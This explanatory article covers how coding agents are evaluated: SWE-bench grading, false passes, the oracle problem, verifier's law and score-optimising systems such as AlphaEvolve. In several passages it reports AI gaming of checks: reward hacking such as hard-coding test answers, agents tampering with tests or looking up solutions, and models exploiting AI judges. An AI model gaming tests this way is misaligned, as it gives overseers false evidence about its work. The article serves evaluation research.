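# Automatic evaluation and human verification of general-purpose coding agents

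## What does it mean to check a coding agent's work?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software with little step-by-step guidance from a person. It combines a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a program called a harness, which lets the model act on a computer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a loop in which the model reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, and receives the results, until it reaches a goal or a stopping condition. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) names Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI Codex as examples, and dates the mainstream use of such tools from the release of Claude Code in February 2025.

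Developers leave very different amounts of work to these agents. Some treat the agent as a powerful editor for mechanical, precisely defined changes. Others practise "vibe coding", giving the agent full authority over the code and its internal design. Ververs and colleagues studied the writings of four early adopters from 2025 and surveyed practitioners in 2026. They found that agents had become much more involved in the work, but people were still accountable for the result. Someone therefore has to do human verification, which means deciding whether the agent produced what they wanted and whether they can use it. Because this takes time, developers and researchers also rely on automatic checks, which return a verdict or a score without a person looking at the agent's work.

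### Pull requests and tests

Programmers usually keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and their change history. To change the code, a contributor opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a parallel version of the code) into another. Collaborators discuss the changes line by line, run automated checks on them and ask for corrections. A maintainer, a person responsible for the repository, decides whether to merge the changes. Many pull requests answer an issue, which is a ticket for reporting a bug or requesting a feature.

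The most familiar automated check is a test, a short program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. Developers keep tests and rerun them after later changes because fixing one part of the software can break another.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Researchers can test coding agents on merged pull requests that include tests, since each one already contains a problem, a solution and a way to check other solutions. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known benchmark of this type, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human-written fix and discarded every case in which the software would not install or no test changed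 from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the hidden tests or the reference patch, which is the change that human developers originally merged. The issue text averages 195 words. The codebase averages 438,000 lines, and the reference patch changes about 33 of them, so much of the agent's job is finding where to edit.

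Once the agent has finished, a grading program takes over:

1. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs the software.
2. It adds the tests from the original pull request.
3. It applies the agent's changes.
4. It runs the tests and records which of them pass.
5. It compares the results with two lists made in advance.

One list holds the fail-to-pass tests, which failed on the old code and passed after the human fix. They check whether the agent solved the problem in the issue. The other list holds the pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the human fix. They check that the agent has not broken anything that used to work. The agent gets credit only if every test on both lists passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older function scores zero.

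One of the tasks comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test calls kernS on that expression and checks that it returns the correct fraction. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a good task because the issue makes the requirement clear and the test covers only that requirement. OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests. It published 500 of the tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified, the version on which most AI companies later reported results.

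Scores on SWE-bench rose quickly. In the original experiments, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best result on the Verified subset was 80.9% by February 2026. It also announces that OpenAI will stop reporting the score, partly because the solutions had appeared in models' training data and partly because some tests rejected correct fixes.

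Even with sound tests, a passing result supports a fairly narrow claim. Jimenez and colleagues warned in the original paper that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable work, since they found model-written code often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human solutions. The tasks are also narrow in range. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of the Verified tasks are bug fixes and 9% are feature requests, and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour. They attribute this to how the tasks were selected. Each had to come from a merged pull request with its own tests, so that solutions could be checked automatically, and this requirement favours small, isolated bugs. Human screeners later removed issues without a clear scope.

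### False passes and false fails

A check can go wrong by accepting work that does not do what the user wanted (a false pass) or by rejecting work that does (a false fail).

Suppose a user asks for a function that takes a date typed as day/month/year and returns it as year-month-day, refusing dates that do not exist. That request is the specification, the written statement of what the software must do. An evaluator writes three hidden tests for it:

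- 05/03/2026 must give 2026-03-05.
- 31/12/2025 must give 2025-12-31.
- 30/02/2026 must produce an error with the text "Invalid date".

One agent writes a function that refuses 30 and 31 February but ignores leap years. Given 29/02/2026, it returns 2026-02-29, a date that doesn't exist. All three tests pass, so the result is a false pass. Another agent handles every date correctly but fails the last test because its error message, "There is no such date", differs from the wording in the test. The user never asked for any particular wording, so this result is a false fail.

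The evaluator can catch the leap-year mistake with a fourth test. But more tests don't fix the other error, rejecting good work, and can make it worse, because each test that requires a detail absent from the request is another way for good work to fail. OpenAI describes the ideal as a set of tests that fully verifies the function, ignores unimportant details of how the programmer wrote it and resists shortcuts. An evaluator can come close to that for a date parser, but most requests are for software with far more behaviour to check.

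### Five kinds of task

How close an automatic check can come depends on the family of tasks, meaning the range of requests an agent is meant to handle. Five kinds of task, from narrowest to broadest, cover most of that range.

1. A function with known outputs, such as the date parser. A program can run the function on chosen inputs and compare the answers with the correct ones.
2. A program with a numerical score, such as one that plans delivery routes with the shortest total distance. A checking program can confirm that each route obeys the rules and then measure its length, and nobody has to know the best possible route beforehand.
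3. A bug fix in an existing repository. Fail-to-pass tests can check the repair and pass-to-pass tests the rest of the software, as in SWE-bench.
4. A feature or web page with visual and design requirements. A program that controls a browser can confirm that the buttons work, but a person, or a model that can interpret images, has to judge whether the page is clear and matches the intended design.
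5. A whole project from a short request, such as "build a booking system for my clinic". Tests can cover whatever behaviour someone has written down. For the rest, somebody has to use the product and compare it with what the clinic needs.

Published benchmarks tend to check work narrowly. In *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, Raykar reviewed several that AI companies often report. Aider Polyglot, for instance, consists of 225 short exercises in six programming languages, and LiveCodeBench uses competitive-programming puzzles. Raykar found that most evaluations come down to making unit tests pass (a unit test covers one small part of a program), because evaluation at scale requires automated verification across all the tasks. In his view, much of the valuable work in software is instead agreeing on a good specification with the people who want the product and then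 writing secure, maintainable code.

Benchmark builders have moved towards the broader tasks. The SWE-bench team has published a multimodal version with 480 issues that include visual elements, and in May 2026 it released ProgramBench, which tests whether models can write meaningful software from scratch. A general-purpose coding agent has to handle all five kinds of task, often for the same user.

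When tests aren't enough to evaluate an agent's work, evaluators can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade it. A language model that does this grading is called an AI judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares code checks, AI judges and human graders. Code checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid solutions that depart from the expected pattern. AI judges can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. Human experts set the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic recommends using code checks wherever they suffice, AI judges where the task needs more flexibility, and human graders sparingly, to validate the other two methods.

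### Three uses of a check

People check agents' work to compare models, to train a model, or to decide whether to use a particular piece of work. A check that is good for one purpose may be bad for another.

For comparing models, a check can make a fair number of mistakes as long as they fall equally on every model. Let q be the share of an agent's work that is right, a the share of wrong work that the check accepts, and b the share of right work that it rejects. The measured pass rate is then

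pass rate = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.

If a check wrongly rejects 10% of correct work and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect work, an agent that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 58%. The better agent still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Even a perfect agent would score only 90%, so a score that stalls near that level may reflect the check rather than the agents. Comparisons also become less reliable when the check's error rates differ between models. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a benchmark's problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had information about details that the tests required but the issue left out. Changes to the grading can also shift scores substantially. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench after researchers fixed the grading and tasks and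 gave the model a less restrictive harness. One of the faults was a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

Training places greater demands on a check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training procedure makes whatever earned a high score more likely in future. If a shortcut produces a false pass, the model will tend to repeat it. For example, a date parser could pass by containing only a table of the answers in the tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. False fails also do harm. Anthropic describes evaluation tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which agents were told to reach a stated score but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. If such a check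 were used for training, it would reward models for ignoring instructions. Training also involves too many attempts for people to judge each one, so it depends on automatic checks far more than the other uses do.

A person deciding whether to use one piece of work usually has no hidden tests for it, because the request is new, and an average over hundreds of tasks does not show whether this particular patch is sound. In the example above, about 3% of the stronger agent's passing work is wrong, as is about 7% of the weaker agent's, and the check does not identify which items those are. A false pass is also more serious here than a false fail, because it can put a fault into software that people rely on, whereas a false fail wastes some time.

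*SWE-RM* (2025) presents a model that scores patches without running them, and its measurements show that a model can rank patches well but be unreliable about whether a single patch is correct. Two versions of the model, trained on different data, were almost equally good at choosing the best of 32 attempts. The first chose a correct patch in 59.6% of cases and the second in 60.2%. Their calibration errors, the typical gap between the confidence a model assigns to a patch and how often such patches are correct, were 0.138 and 0.034 respectively. Either version would do for picking the most promising attempt, but the second is much more useful to a developer who has a single patch and wants to know how far to trust it. Even the second version gives only a probability, so the developer still has to decide how much risk to accept in the project.

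## Why is checking harder when the tasks are more varied?

To write a test, a tester has to know what the software should do with a given input. For the date parser, this is quick to work out. For the clinic's booking system, somebody has to decide what happens when two patients ask for the same slot, or when a doctor falls ill on a day with twenty appointments, and they can't find the answer by reading the code. Software testers were writing about this difficulty decades before coding agents existed, and it is much of the reason general-purpose agents are hard to check.

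### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. It can be a list of expected results or, as *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* notes, a reference program that generates them. The oracle problem is the difficulty of finding such a procedure. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-testable Programs* described its extreme form, in which sometimes no oracle exists, and sometimes the correct output can be worked out in theory but is too difficult to work out in practice. An example is a program that someone wrote because they did not know the answer.

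Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, surveyed 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012. They point out that nearly four decades of research had brought many advances in generating test inputs automatically, but that none of this work helps a tester decide whether the resulting output is right.

Their definitions make the two kinds of error from the previous section more exact. Let x be a record of what a tester did to a program and how it responded, D an oracle, and G the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(x) ⇒ G(x), meaning that everything it accepts is right. It is complete if G(x) ⇒ D(x), meaning that it accepts everything that is right. On any one run, a sound oracle gives no false passes and a complete oracle gives no false fails. Barr and colleagues say that oracles cannot in general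 be both sound and complete, and that nobody can know G except in the most trivial cases. An oracle may also give no verdict at all on some behaviour. The leap-year mistake got through this way because none of the three tests covered 29 February.

For some programs, a single rule is enough to check every run. If a program should square its input, for example, the rule is that the output equals the input squared. Where no such rule exists, testers look for partial substitutes. They can compare a program with its previous version, which is roughly what the pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench do. They can also use a metamorphic relation, a known connection between the answers to different inputs. For instance, if every distance on a map doubles, the length of the shortest delivery route should double too, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct length in either case. But a broken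 route planner that always returns zero would also pass.

The most widely applicable oracles are implicit ones, which rest on general knowledge, such as that a crash is nearly always an error. Barr and colleagues note that these oracles need neither a specification nor any knowledge of what the program is for, so they work on nearly all programs. For the same reason, they catch only blatant faults. A crash detector works equally well on a date parser and a booking system, but it won't detect that the booking system books patients for the wrong day. Barr and colleagues found that for most testing in industry, testers had neither a formal specification nor an automated partial oracle, so a person had to check the behaviour by hand.

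### Programs that no specification settles

The rule o = i² works as an oracle because it states everything anyone wants from a squaring program. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, classified programs partly by whether such a statement exists. A summary of his paper under the same title, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), sets out three types, which fit the tasks described earlier as follows:

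- An S-program has a specification that formally defines what it does, and the programmer's only concern is to satisfy it. The date parser comes close.
- A P-program solves a real-world problem by way of a simplified model. A route planner minimises distance on a map. If the drivers then sit in traffic, the program has to change, even though its routes really were the shortest.
- An E-program mechanises a human or social activity and becomes part of the world it models. Once the clinic uses its booking system, patients book at different hours and receptionists do different work, which changes what the clinic needs from the system.

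Someone can in principle prove an S-program correct, but Lehman held that an E-program's behavior in operation is what matters. An E-program can be "formally correct but useless", or it can violate its specification and still satisfy its users.

Lehman also asserted that developers can always keep dividing a P- or E-program until every module is an S-program. If so, even broad tasks have parts that can be tested. The booking system will contain a date parser, a function that finds free slots and another that formats reminders, and each can have its own tests. But even if every module passes, they may be the wrong modules to build. In SWE-bench, contributors and maintainers had done this dividing before the benchmark existed. They had agreed that a particular behaviour was a bug and had recorded in a test what should happen instead. An agent asked to "build a booking system for my clinic"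 has to make those decisions itself, and a check on its work has to cover them too.

*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify, and compares it to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. The objection applies to coding agents because checking gets harder for at least four reasons as tasks become more varied, and a fix for one may not help with another.

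### Many different solutions are right

A function that sorts numbers has one correct output for each list. A route planner has many acceptable outputs, but a short program can check any of them. A booking page has countless acceptable versions, and nobody has a formula for which ones are acceptable.

Loosening a test so that it accepts more working solutions can also make it accept broken ones. Suppose an evaluator writes a test that opens the page in a browser, clicks the button marked "Book" and looks for a confirmation message. An agent that labels the button "Confirm appointment" fails, even though the page would work for the patient. The evaluator can change the test to accept any button that leads to a confirmation message, but then an agent can pass with a page that shows the message and saves nothing. A better test would look for the appointment in the database, but the evaluator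 would have to assume something about how the agent stores appointments, and a working page that stores them differently could fail.

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, reports in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that in extreme cases, the tests for tasks built from GitHub pull requests hard-code typos as the expected output. An agent that spelled the words correctly would fail these tests.

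### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The clinic's manager is unlikely to write that two patients cannot have the same slot, that a cancelled slot should become free again, or that one patient must not see another's appointments, because these things are too obvious to mention. The Qwen Team argues that people often cannot state all their expectations until a counterexample shows what they left out, and that such counterexamples are hard to predict. Even pull requests in established projects have this problem. The intended change may depend on conversations elsewhere, the project's conventions or its maintainers' expectations, and the Qwen Team found instructions that referred to private Slack discussions.

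Agents may guess such requirements well or badly, but an evaluator cannot write a test for a requirement nobody has thought of. The risk that the work misses at least one requirement grows quickly with the number left unchecked. If work that passes the tests meets each unchecked requirement with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then it meets all n of them with probability 0.95ⁿ.

| Unchecked requirements | Probability that passing work meets them all |
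|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |

A bug fix might leave a couple of requirements unchecked, whereas a whole product could easily leave ten or twenty. To have a 0.90 chance of meeting all of ten unchecked requirements, the agent would have to meet each one about 99% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. An agent that misunderstands the request may miss several requirements at once, so that its failures fall on fewer pieces of work. With ten requirements at 0.95 each, the probability of meeting all of them can be anywhere from 0.50, if no piece of work misses more than one, to 0.95, if the failures always occur together. The table therefore gives a plausible middle case. An evaluator cannot tell where in that range an agent falls without looking at the requirements themselves.

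### Qualities that do not show when the code runs

Two programs that behave identically on every input will get the same result on every test of their behaviour, even if one is clear and the other is so tangled that colleagues would avoid changing it. More tests will not distinguish them, because they differ only in how the code is written.

Tests can cover more than a program's functions. Barr and colleagues count running time, power consumption and other measurable effects among the things a tester can observe, so a test can catch a slow program. Security holes are harder to catch because they show only when the code runs on certain inputs, which an attacker may think of before the tester does. No input reveals how readable the code is or how easy it is to change.

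They matter because most software is used for a long time. According to a figure Lehman cites, maintenance took about 70% of total US spending on programs in 1977, and development only about 30%. He counts every change after the first version as maintenance, including improvements and extensions as well as repairs. The figure is nearly fifty years old, and coding agents may change the proportions. But unclear code slows down anyone who has to extend a program later, and tests run on the day of delivery don't measure that delay.

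Automatic tools can measure properties of a program's text, such as the length of its functions, without running it. These measurements are an imperfect proxy for readability, because an agent can improve its score by splitting a long function into ten short ones with meaningless names.

### A check built for one task does not transfer

The SymPy test described earlier can't check a fix for the next bug in SymPy, let alone a booking system. Someone has to build a new check for each new task, and whether this is worth the effort depends on how often they will use the check.

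Let C be the cost of building a check, r the cost of running it once, and h the cost of having a person review one piece of work. For n pieces of work on the same task, the check is cheaper than review when

C + nr < nh.

Suppose a set of tests takes three hours to write and almost no time to run, while reviewing one attempt takes an hour. The tests save time from the fourth attempt onward. A benchmark easily reaches that number because researchers run the same tests on every new model, often several times. But a user's request usually occurs only once, so an automatic check has to take less time to create and run than the one review it replaces. This is hard because writing good tests for a new feature requires working out what it should do in ordinary and unusual cases, which is already a large part of a reviewer's work.

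*rethinking verifiability* draws a related distinction between tasks that come with test cases and tasks that someone can verify only with privileged information, such as the answers to competition problems. A new request for software often comes with neither test cases nor privileged information. Barr and colleagues also stress that oracles are difficult to construct. They called reusing oracles an important problem for future research and suggested sharing them between related versions of a program. Developers already get some reuse of this kind. For example, the tests for the booking system stay in its repository and protect it against later mistakes, which raises n for everything they cover.

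An agent can also write the tests itself, which makes C look very small. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) suggests that many model-generated unit tests can verify larger systems almost automatically, "to an extent". But if the agent has misread the request, its tests will probably contain the same misreading, so somebody still has to compare them with what the user wanted.

The Qwen Team's results suggest that even a capable model has difficulty judging whether tests match a task's instruction. The team built an AI judge that could explore a repository, run commands and read the tests, and used it to assess whether each instruction was clear and whether the tests matched it. The team then compared the verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were right with the share of true positives it found.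 Five versions of the judge scored between 91 and 95 for clarity but only between 75 and 81 for matching. The version that scored best on matching also had the reference patch, which is not available for a new request.

Unlike the other three causes, this one is purely a matter of expense, because someone with enough money could commission a separate check for every request. Paying more test writers would not, for example, supply the requirements that the clinic's manager has not thought of. One commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks much sooner if they are merely expensive to verify than if they are hard to verify for other reasons.

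### What false passes do to accepted work

All of this matters to a user because it changes how much they can trust work that has passed. Let p be the share of an agent's work that is good (written q in the earlier formula for the pass rate), a the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate. The check accepts p(1 − b) of good work and (1 − p)a of bad work, so the share of accepted work that is good is

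p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a].

If half of an agent's work is good and a check rejects 5% of good work, then 47.5% of all the work is good and accepted. If the check also accepts 10% of bad work, another 5% of all the work is bad and accepted, so 90% of the accepted work is good (0.475/0.525). If the check instead accepts half of the bad work, that share falls to 66% (0.475/0.725). The table gives the same calculation for a stronger and a weaker agent, with b, the share of good work rejected, still at 0.05.

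| Share of work that is good | a = 0.1 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97% | 93% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 76% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 44% | 32% |

False fails affect the good share much less. For the middle agent with a = 0.1, raising b from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the good share only from 90% to 89%, though the check now rejects a fifth of the good work.

Unchecked requirements can raise the false-pass rate, a. Suppose 70% of an agent's work meets every requirement that the tests cover, and the tests judge those requirements without error. If there are two unchecked requirements, and the work has a 0.95 chance of meeting each, the false-pass rate is 0.19. With ten, it rises to 0.48, even though the tests are no worse, and the share of the agent's work that is good falls from 63% to 42%. Users with broader tasks are therefore likely to move both down and to the right in the table.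 An evaluator who trusts a check on a whole product as much as on bug fixes will overestimate what a pass means.

### Three criteria for a good check

*The Verification Horizon* proposes three criteria for judging checks, mainly with training in mind. Scalability is whether the check can cheaply produce as many verdicts as training requires. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the verdict reflects. Robustness is whether the verdict stays faithful across varied and adversarial inputs, including work from a model trained to score well on that check. According to the Qwen Team, most existing methods satisfy only two of the three.

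| Method | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only to a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| AI judges | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit them |
| Human expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

The entries are approximate. Unit tests are robust only with precautions, because agents in the team's own training experiments looked up existing solutions or tampered with the tests. Human review is faithful if the reviewer knows what the user wanted. For example, an expert a lab hires to grade software for a clinic may understand the code well but still have to guess what the receptionists need.

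Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, set a similar standard. They say a check should be sound, take much less effort than producing the work, and be robust against a model trained to beat it. They claim that such checks exist today only in formally grounded domains, and give proof checkers, the rules of games and program execution as examples. This is compatible with the Qwen Team's finding that tests of running code capture only a little of what users want, because the two mean different things by a correct verdict. Running a program is a sound way to establish what it returns for a certain input, but it provides no evidence that the user wanted that output. In Lehman's terms, Reddy M and Karmakar's examples suit S-programs, while most software that people pay for has to work as an E-program.

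### Is verifying harder than generating?

The Qwen Team claims that for coding agents, reliably verifying a solution has become harder than finding one, the reverse of a classical intuition in computing. It argues that stronger models and better harnesses have made complex candidate solutions easy to generate.

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the best-known recent statement of the older view that checking a solution can be much easier than producing one. Sudoku puzzles take a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Wei says that the code behind a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. *LLM's Verification Problem* also lists coding among the tasks that are easier to verify than to solve, because people can compile and run the code. Reddy M and Karmakar agree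 that checking often takes far less effort than generating.

Wei claims only that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, and he lists exceptions. Checking that someone else's data-processing program works can take as long as writing it, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing one. He also observes that people can make verification easier by preparing for it, for instance by writing test cases with ample coverage.

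That preparation accounts for most of the disagreement. Verifying software involves deciding what it should do, turning that decision into a check, and applying the check. Wei's favourable coding cases cover only the last step, after someone has done the first two, while the Qwen Team counts all three. When the specification is fixed and good tests for it exist, the two sides largely agree that running the tests is far quicker than writing the software. The Qwen Team itself calls tests reliable and easy to scale.

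The Instagram example also depends on a fixed specification. A layperson can check a copy because Instagram already exists and they know how it behaves. In a few minutes they can upload a photograph and see whether it appears, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, copes with a million users or has code that its engineers can change. The check is quick partly because it leaves out things like these, which the engineers spent many of those years on.

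Even when the specification is fixed, a clear requirement can cover too many cases to try, such as "never lose a booking, whatever order the requests arrive in". An agent may write a plausible program for this in ten minutes, but tests cover only some of the possible orders, and a proof that covers them all may take much longer. A fixed specification can also be incomplete, and then training will tend to push a model towards whatever the check leaves out. This is the Qwen Team's strongest argument against the idea that verification can be solved once and for all.

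Wei and the Qwen Team also compare different things. Wei compares the effort of solving a given task with the effort of verifying the solution, while the Qwen Team describes a change over time. For example, a feature might once have taken a developer eight hours to write and a colleague one hour to review. If an agent now writes it in ten minutes and the review still takes an hour, verification has gone from an eighth of the writing time to six times the writing time. The review is no harder than before, but it now takes up most of the total time. So the Qwen Team can be right that verification is the bottleneck even where checking the feature remains much easier than writing it by hand.

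Wei concludes more broadly that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily developers can verify the result. He calls this verifier's law. His evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them, but he adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. Benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, and we cannot tell from them how much of the progress is due to verifiability. The law is still plausible, mainly because training needs many fast and accurate verdicts. If it is right, agents will improve fastest on the parts of software work that people have already made checkable, and scores on those parts will be a poor guide to performance on the rest.

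### What Rice's theorem shows

The Qwen Team also supports its view with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory. The theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend on what a program does rather than how its text looks. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

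No algorithm can always tell whether a program is a correct date parser. If one could, it could also tell whether any program M eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. To test M, we would write a new program that runs M, discards the result and then parses the date correctly. The new program is a correct date parser exactly when M stops, because if M runs forever, the parsing never starts.

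The theorem rules out a universal checker that always answers and is always right, even for a perfectly clear specification. To that extent it supports the Qwen Team's statement that a perfect verifier is not a realistic target. But a programmer can still prove that one particular date parser is correct. A checker can answer "don't know" in difficult cases, or an evaluator can require agents to supply a proof with their code and use a proof assistant such as Lean to check the proof mechanically. And if the date parser's input is limited to two digits, two digits and four digits, with a time limit on each run, a computer can try all 100 million possible inputs.

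The theorem does not establish that verifying is harder than generating, either. It concerns a checker that must handle every program anyone could write, whereas an agent only has to produce one program and can choose one that is easy to check. The theorem also assumes an exact definition of the property being checked, and nobody has one for the clinic's booking system. Above all, it applies equally to the date parser and the booking system, so it cannot explain why an evaluator can test the first almost completely and the second only in part.

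## When does optimising against an automatic score work?

An automatic check can guide an agent's work as well as grade it. The agent makes a change, reads the score, keeps the change if the score went up, and repeats this, perhaps thousands of times without human supervision. On some tasks this has produced better solutions than people had found. But an agent that searches hard for high scores also tends to find work that the check wrongly accepts, so a fault in the check that hardly matters in a single evaluation can ruin the result of a long search.

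### Narrow tasks with a numerical score

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, works on tasks where a program can score every solution. One task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square with sides of length 1 to maximise the sum of their radii. A short program can check that every circle lies inside the square, check all 325 pairs for overlaps and add up the radii.

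According to Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to start from and an evaluation function, which is the code that returns the score. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe the loop that follows:

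1. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better-scoring programs it has found so far.
2. A language model reads them, along with the user's advice, and proposes edits.
3. The evaluation function runs each edited program within a fixed time limit and scores it.
4. The higher-scoring programs join the pool for the next round.

The selection also keeps some variety in the pool by balancing the score against differences in features such as program length, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

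*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the goal of this search as

p* = arg max V(p),

meaning the program p to which the evaluation function V gives the highest value. The user's advice influences which edits the model proposes, but it is mainly V that decides which programs survive. Anything the user wants therefore has to be in V.

For hard problems, AlphaEvolve usually writes a program that searches for a solution, rather than writing the solution directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and is scored on the best one it finds. One slow, compute-heavy call to a language model can then start millions of trials that each take little compute.

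Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. For one of the simpler problems, they beat the published result with a few dollars' worth of model calls. Businesses use AlphaEvolve on practical problems of the same kind. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that FM Logistic improved its routing efficiency by 10.4% over solutions it had already optimised heavily, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Google DeepMind is describing its own product, but distance is easy to measure and the baseline was strong.

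AlphaEvolve's developers say the need for automatic evaluation is also a limitation, because it excludes tasks that require manual experiments. Georgiev and colleagues add that the system is best at problems with a smooth score on which it can "hill-climb", and that it sometimes struggles elsewhere. With a smooth score, a slightly better program gets a slightly higher number, which shows that the search is moving in the right direction. The SWE-bench tests don't provide this, because a patch that is one line away from working scores zero, the same as a patch that breaks everything.

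### What people still have to supply

Georgiev and colleagues needed, on average, at most a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve, but that figure applies to people who already have experience in stating problems for it. Bäuerle and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's in-house experts spent many months learning how to state problems so that AlphaEvolve would produce valid solutions. One example is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Asking directly for the best set of points worked less well than asking for a time-limited search that improved the points and the search method together.

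The researchers then built the experts' knowledge into an interface and gave it to 11 outside mathematicians, who created more than 2,300 experiments in three months. The researchers call this work "intentmaking", discovering and refining a goal by seeing what the system does with it. Even with a clear mathematical aim, users were at first unsure about many aspects of how to define the problem. In internal tests, the first description and the setup an AI assistant produced from it were not always fully correct.

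One reason for revising a setup was what the study calls "meaningless progress", in which candidates raised their score without solving the problem. The interface is meant to prevent this before an expensive run begins. A critique agent checks the setup for known patterns of reward hacking, and a short trial run shows the mathematician the scores and pictures of the constructions. A person can often tell from a picture that a high-scoring arrangement is nonsense, even if they could not have listed in advance all the ways it might go wrong.

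Evaluation functions can also contain ordinary mistakes. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), whose *ThetaEvolve* presents an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, say that people have to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand for each task. They report that the function AlphaEvolve's developers provided for one mathematical problem had several typos, so it scored a different problem. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from the corrected function.

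For the circle problem, Wang and colleagues could work out how much a loose check mattered. Their check tolerated overlaps of up to 0.000001. Shrinking all 26 radii by that amount removes the overlaps and lowers the total by 0.000026. Their best arrangement beat AlphaEvolve's by about 0.00012 (2.635983 against 2.635863), so it would still lead under the strict rule. Evaluators of ordinary software can rarely calculate the most harm a loose check could do, because they have no formula connecting the mistake to what the user wanted.

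### Large projects with an existing program to copy

A large project can also have a good automatic check if an existing program already does what the new one should do. Two projects from 2026 show to what extent this works.

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

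Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wrote that the check had to be "nearly perfect", since Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. He had unusually good material for tests because C compilers have existed for decades. He could use published test suites, check whether well-known open-source programs compiled and ran, and compare the new compiler with GCC, an established one. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault in compiling Linux, he wrote a test that compiled most of the files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If Linux then worked, the fault was not in the remainder; if it failed, the test could narrow the fault down by switching some of those files back to GCC. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

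The new compiler passed 99% of most of the test suites. Its other results were more mixed:

- The programs it produced ran correctly but slowly. Even with every optimisation on, they were less efficient than GCC's output with every optimisation off.
- Carlini judged the code reasonable, but nowhere near what an expert would write.
- It compiled many projects but not all, so it could not simply replace an existing compiler.
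- New features and repairs often broke things that had worked. Carlini added stricter automatic testing to stop this, but it remained a problem near the end.

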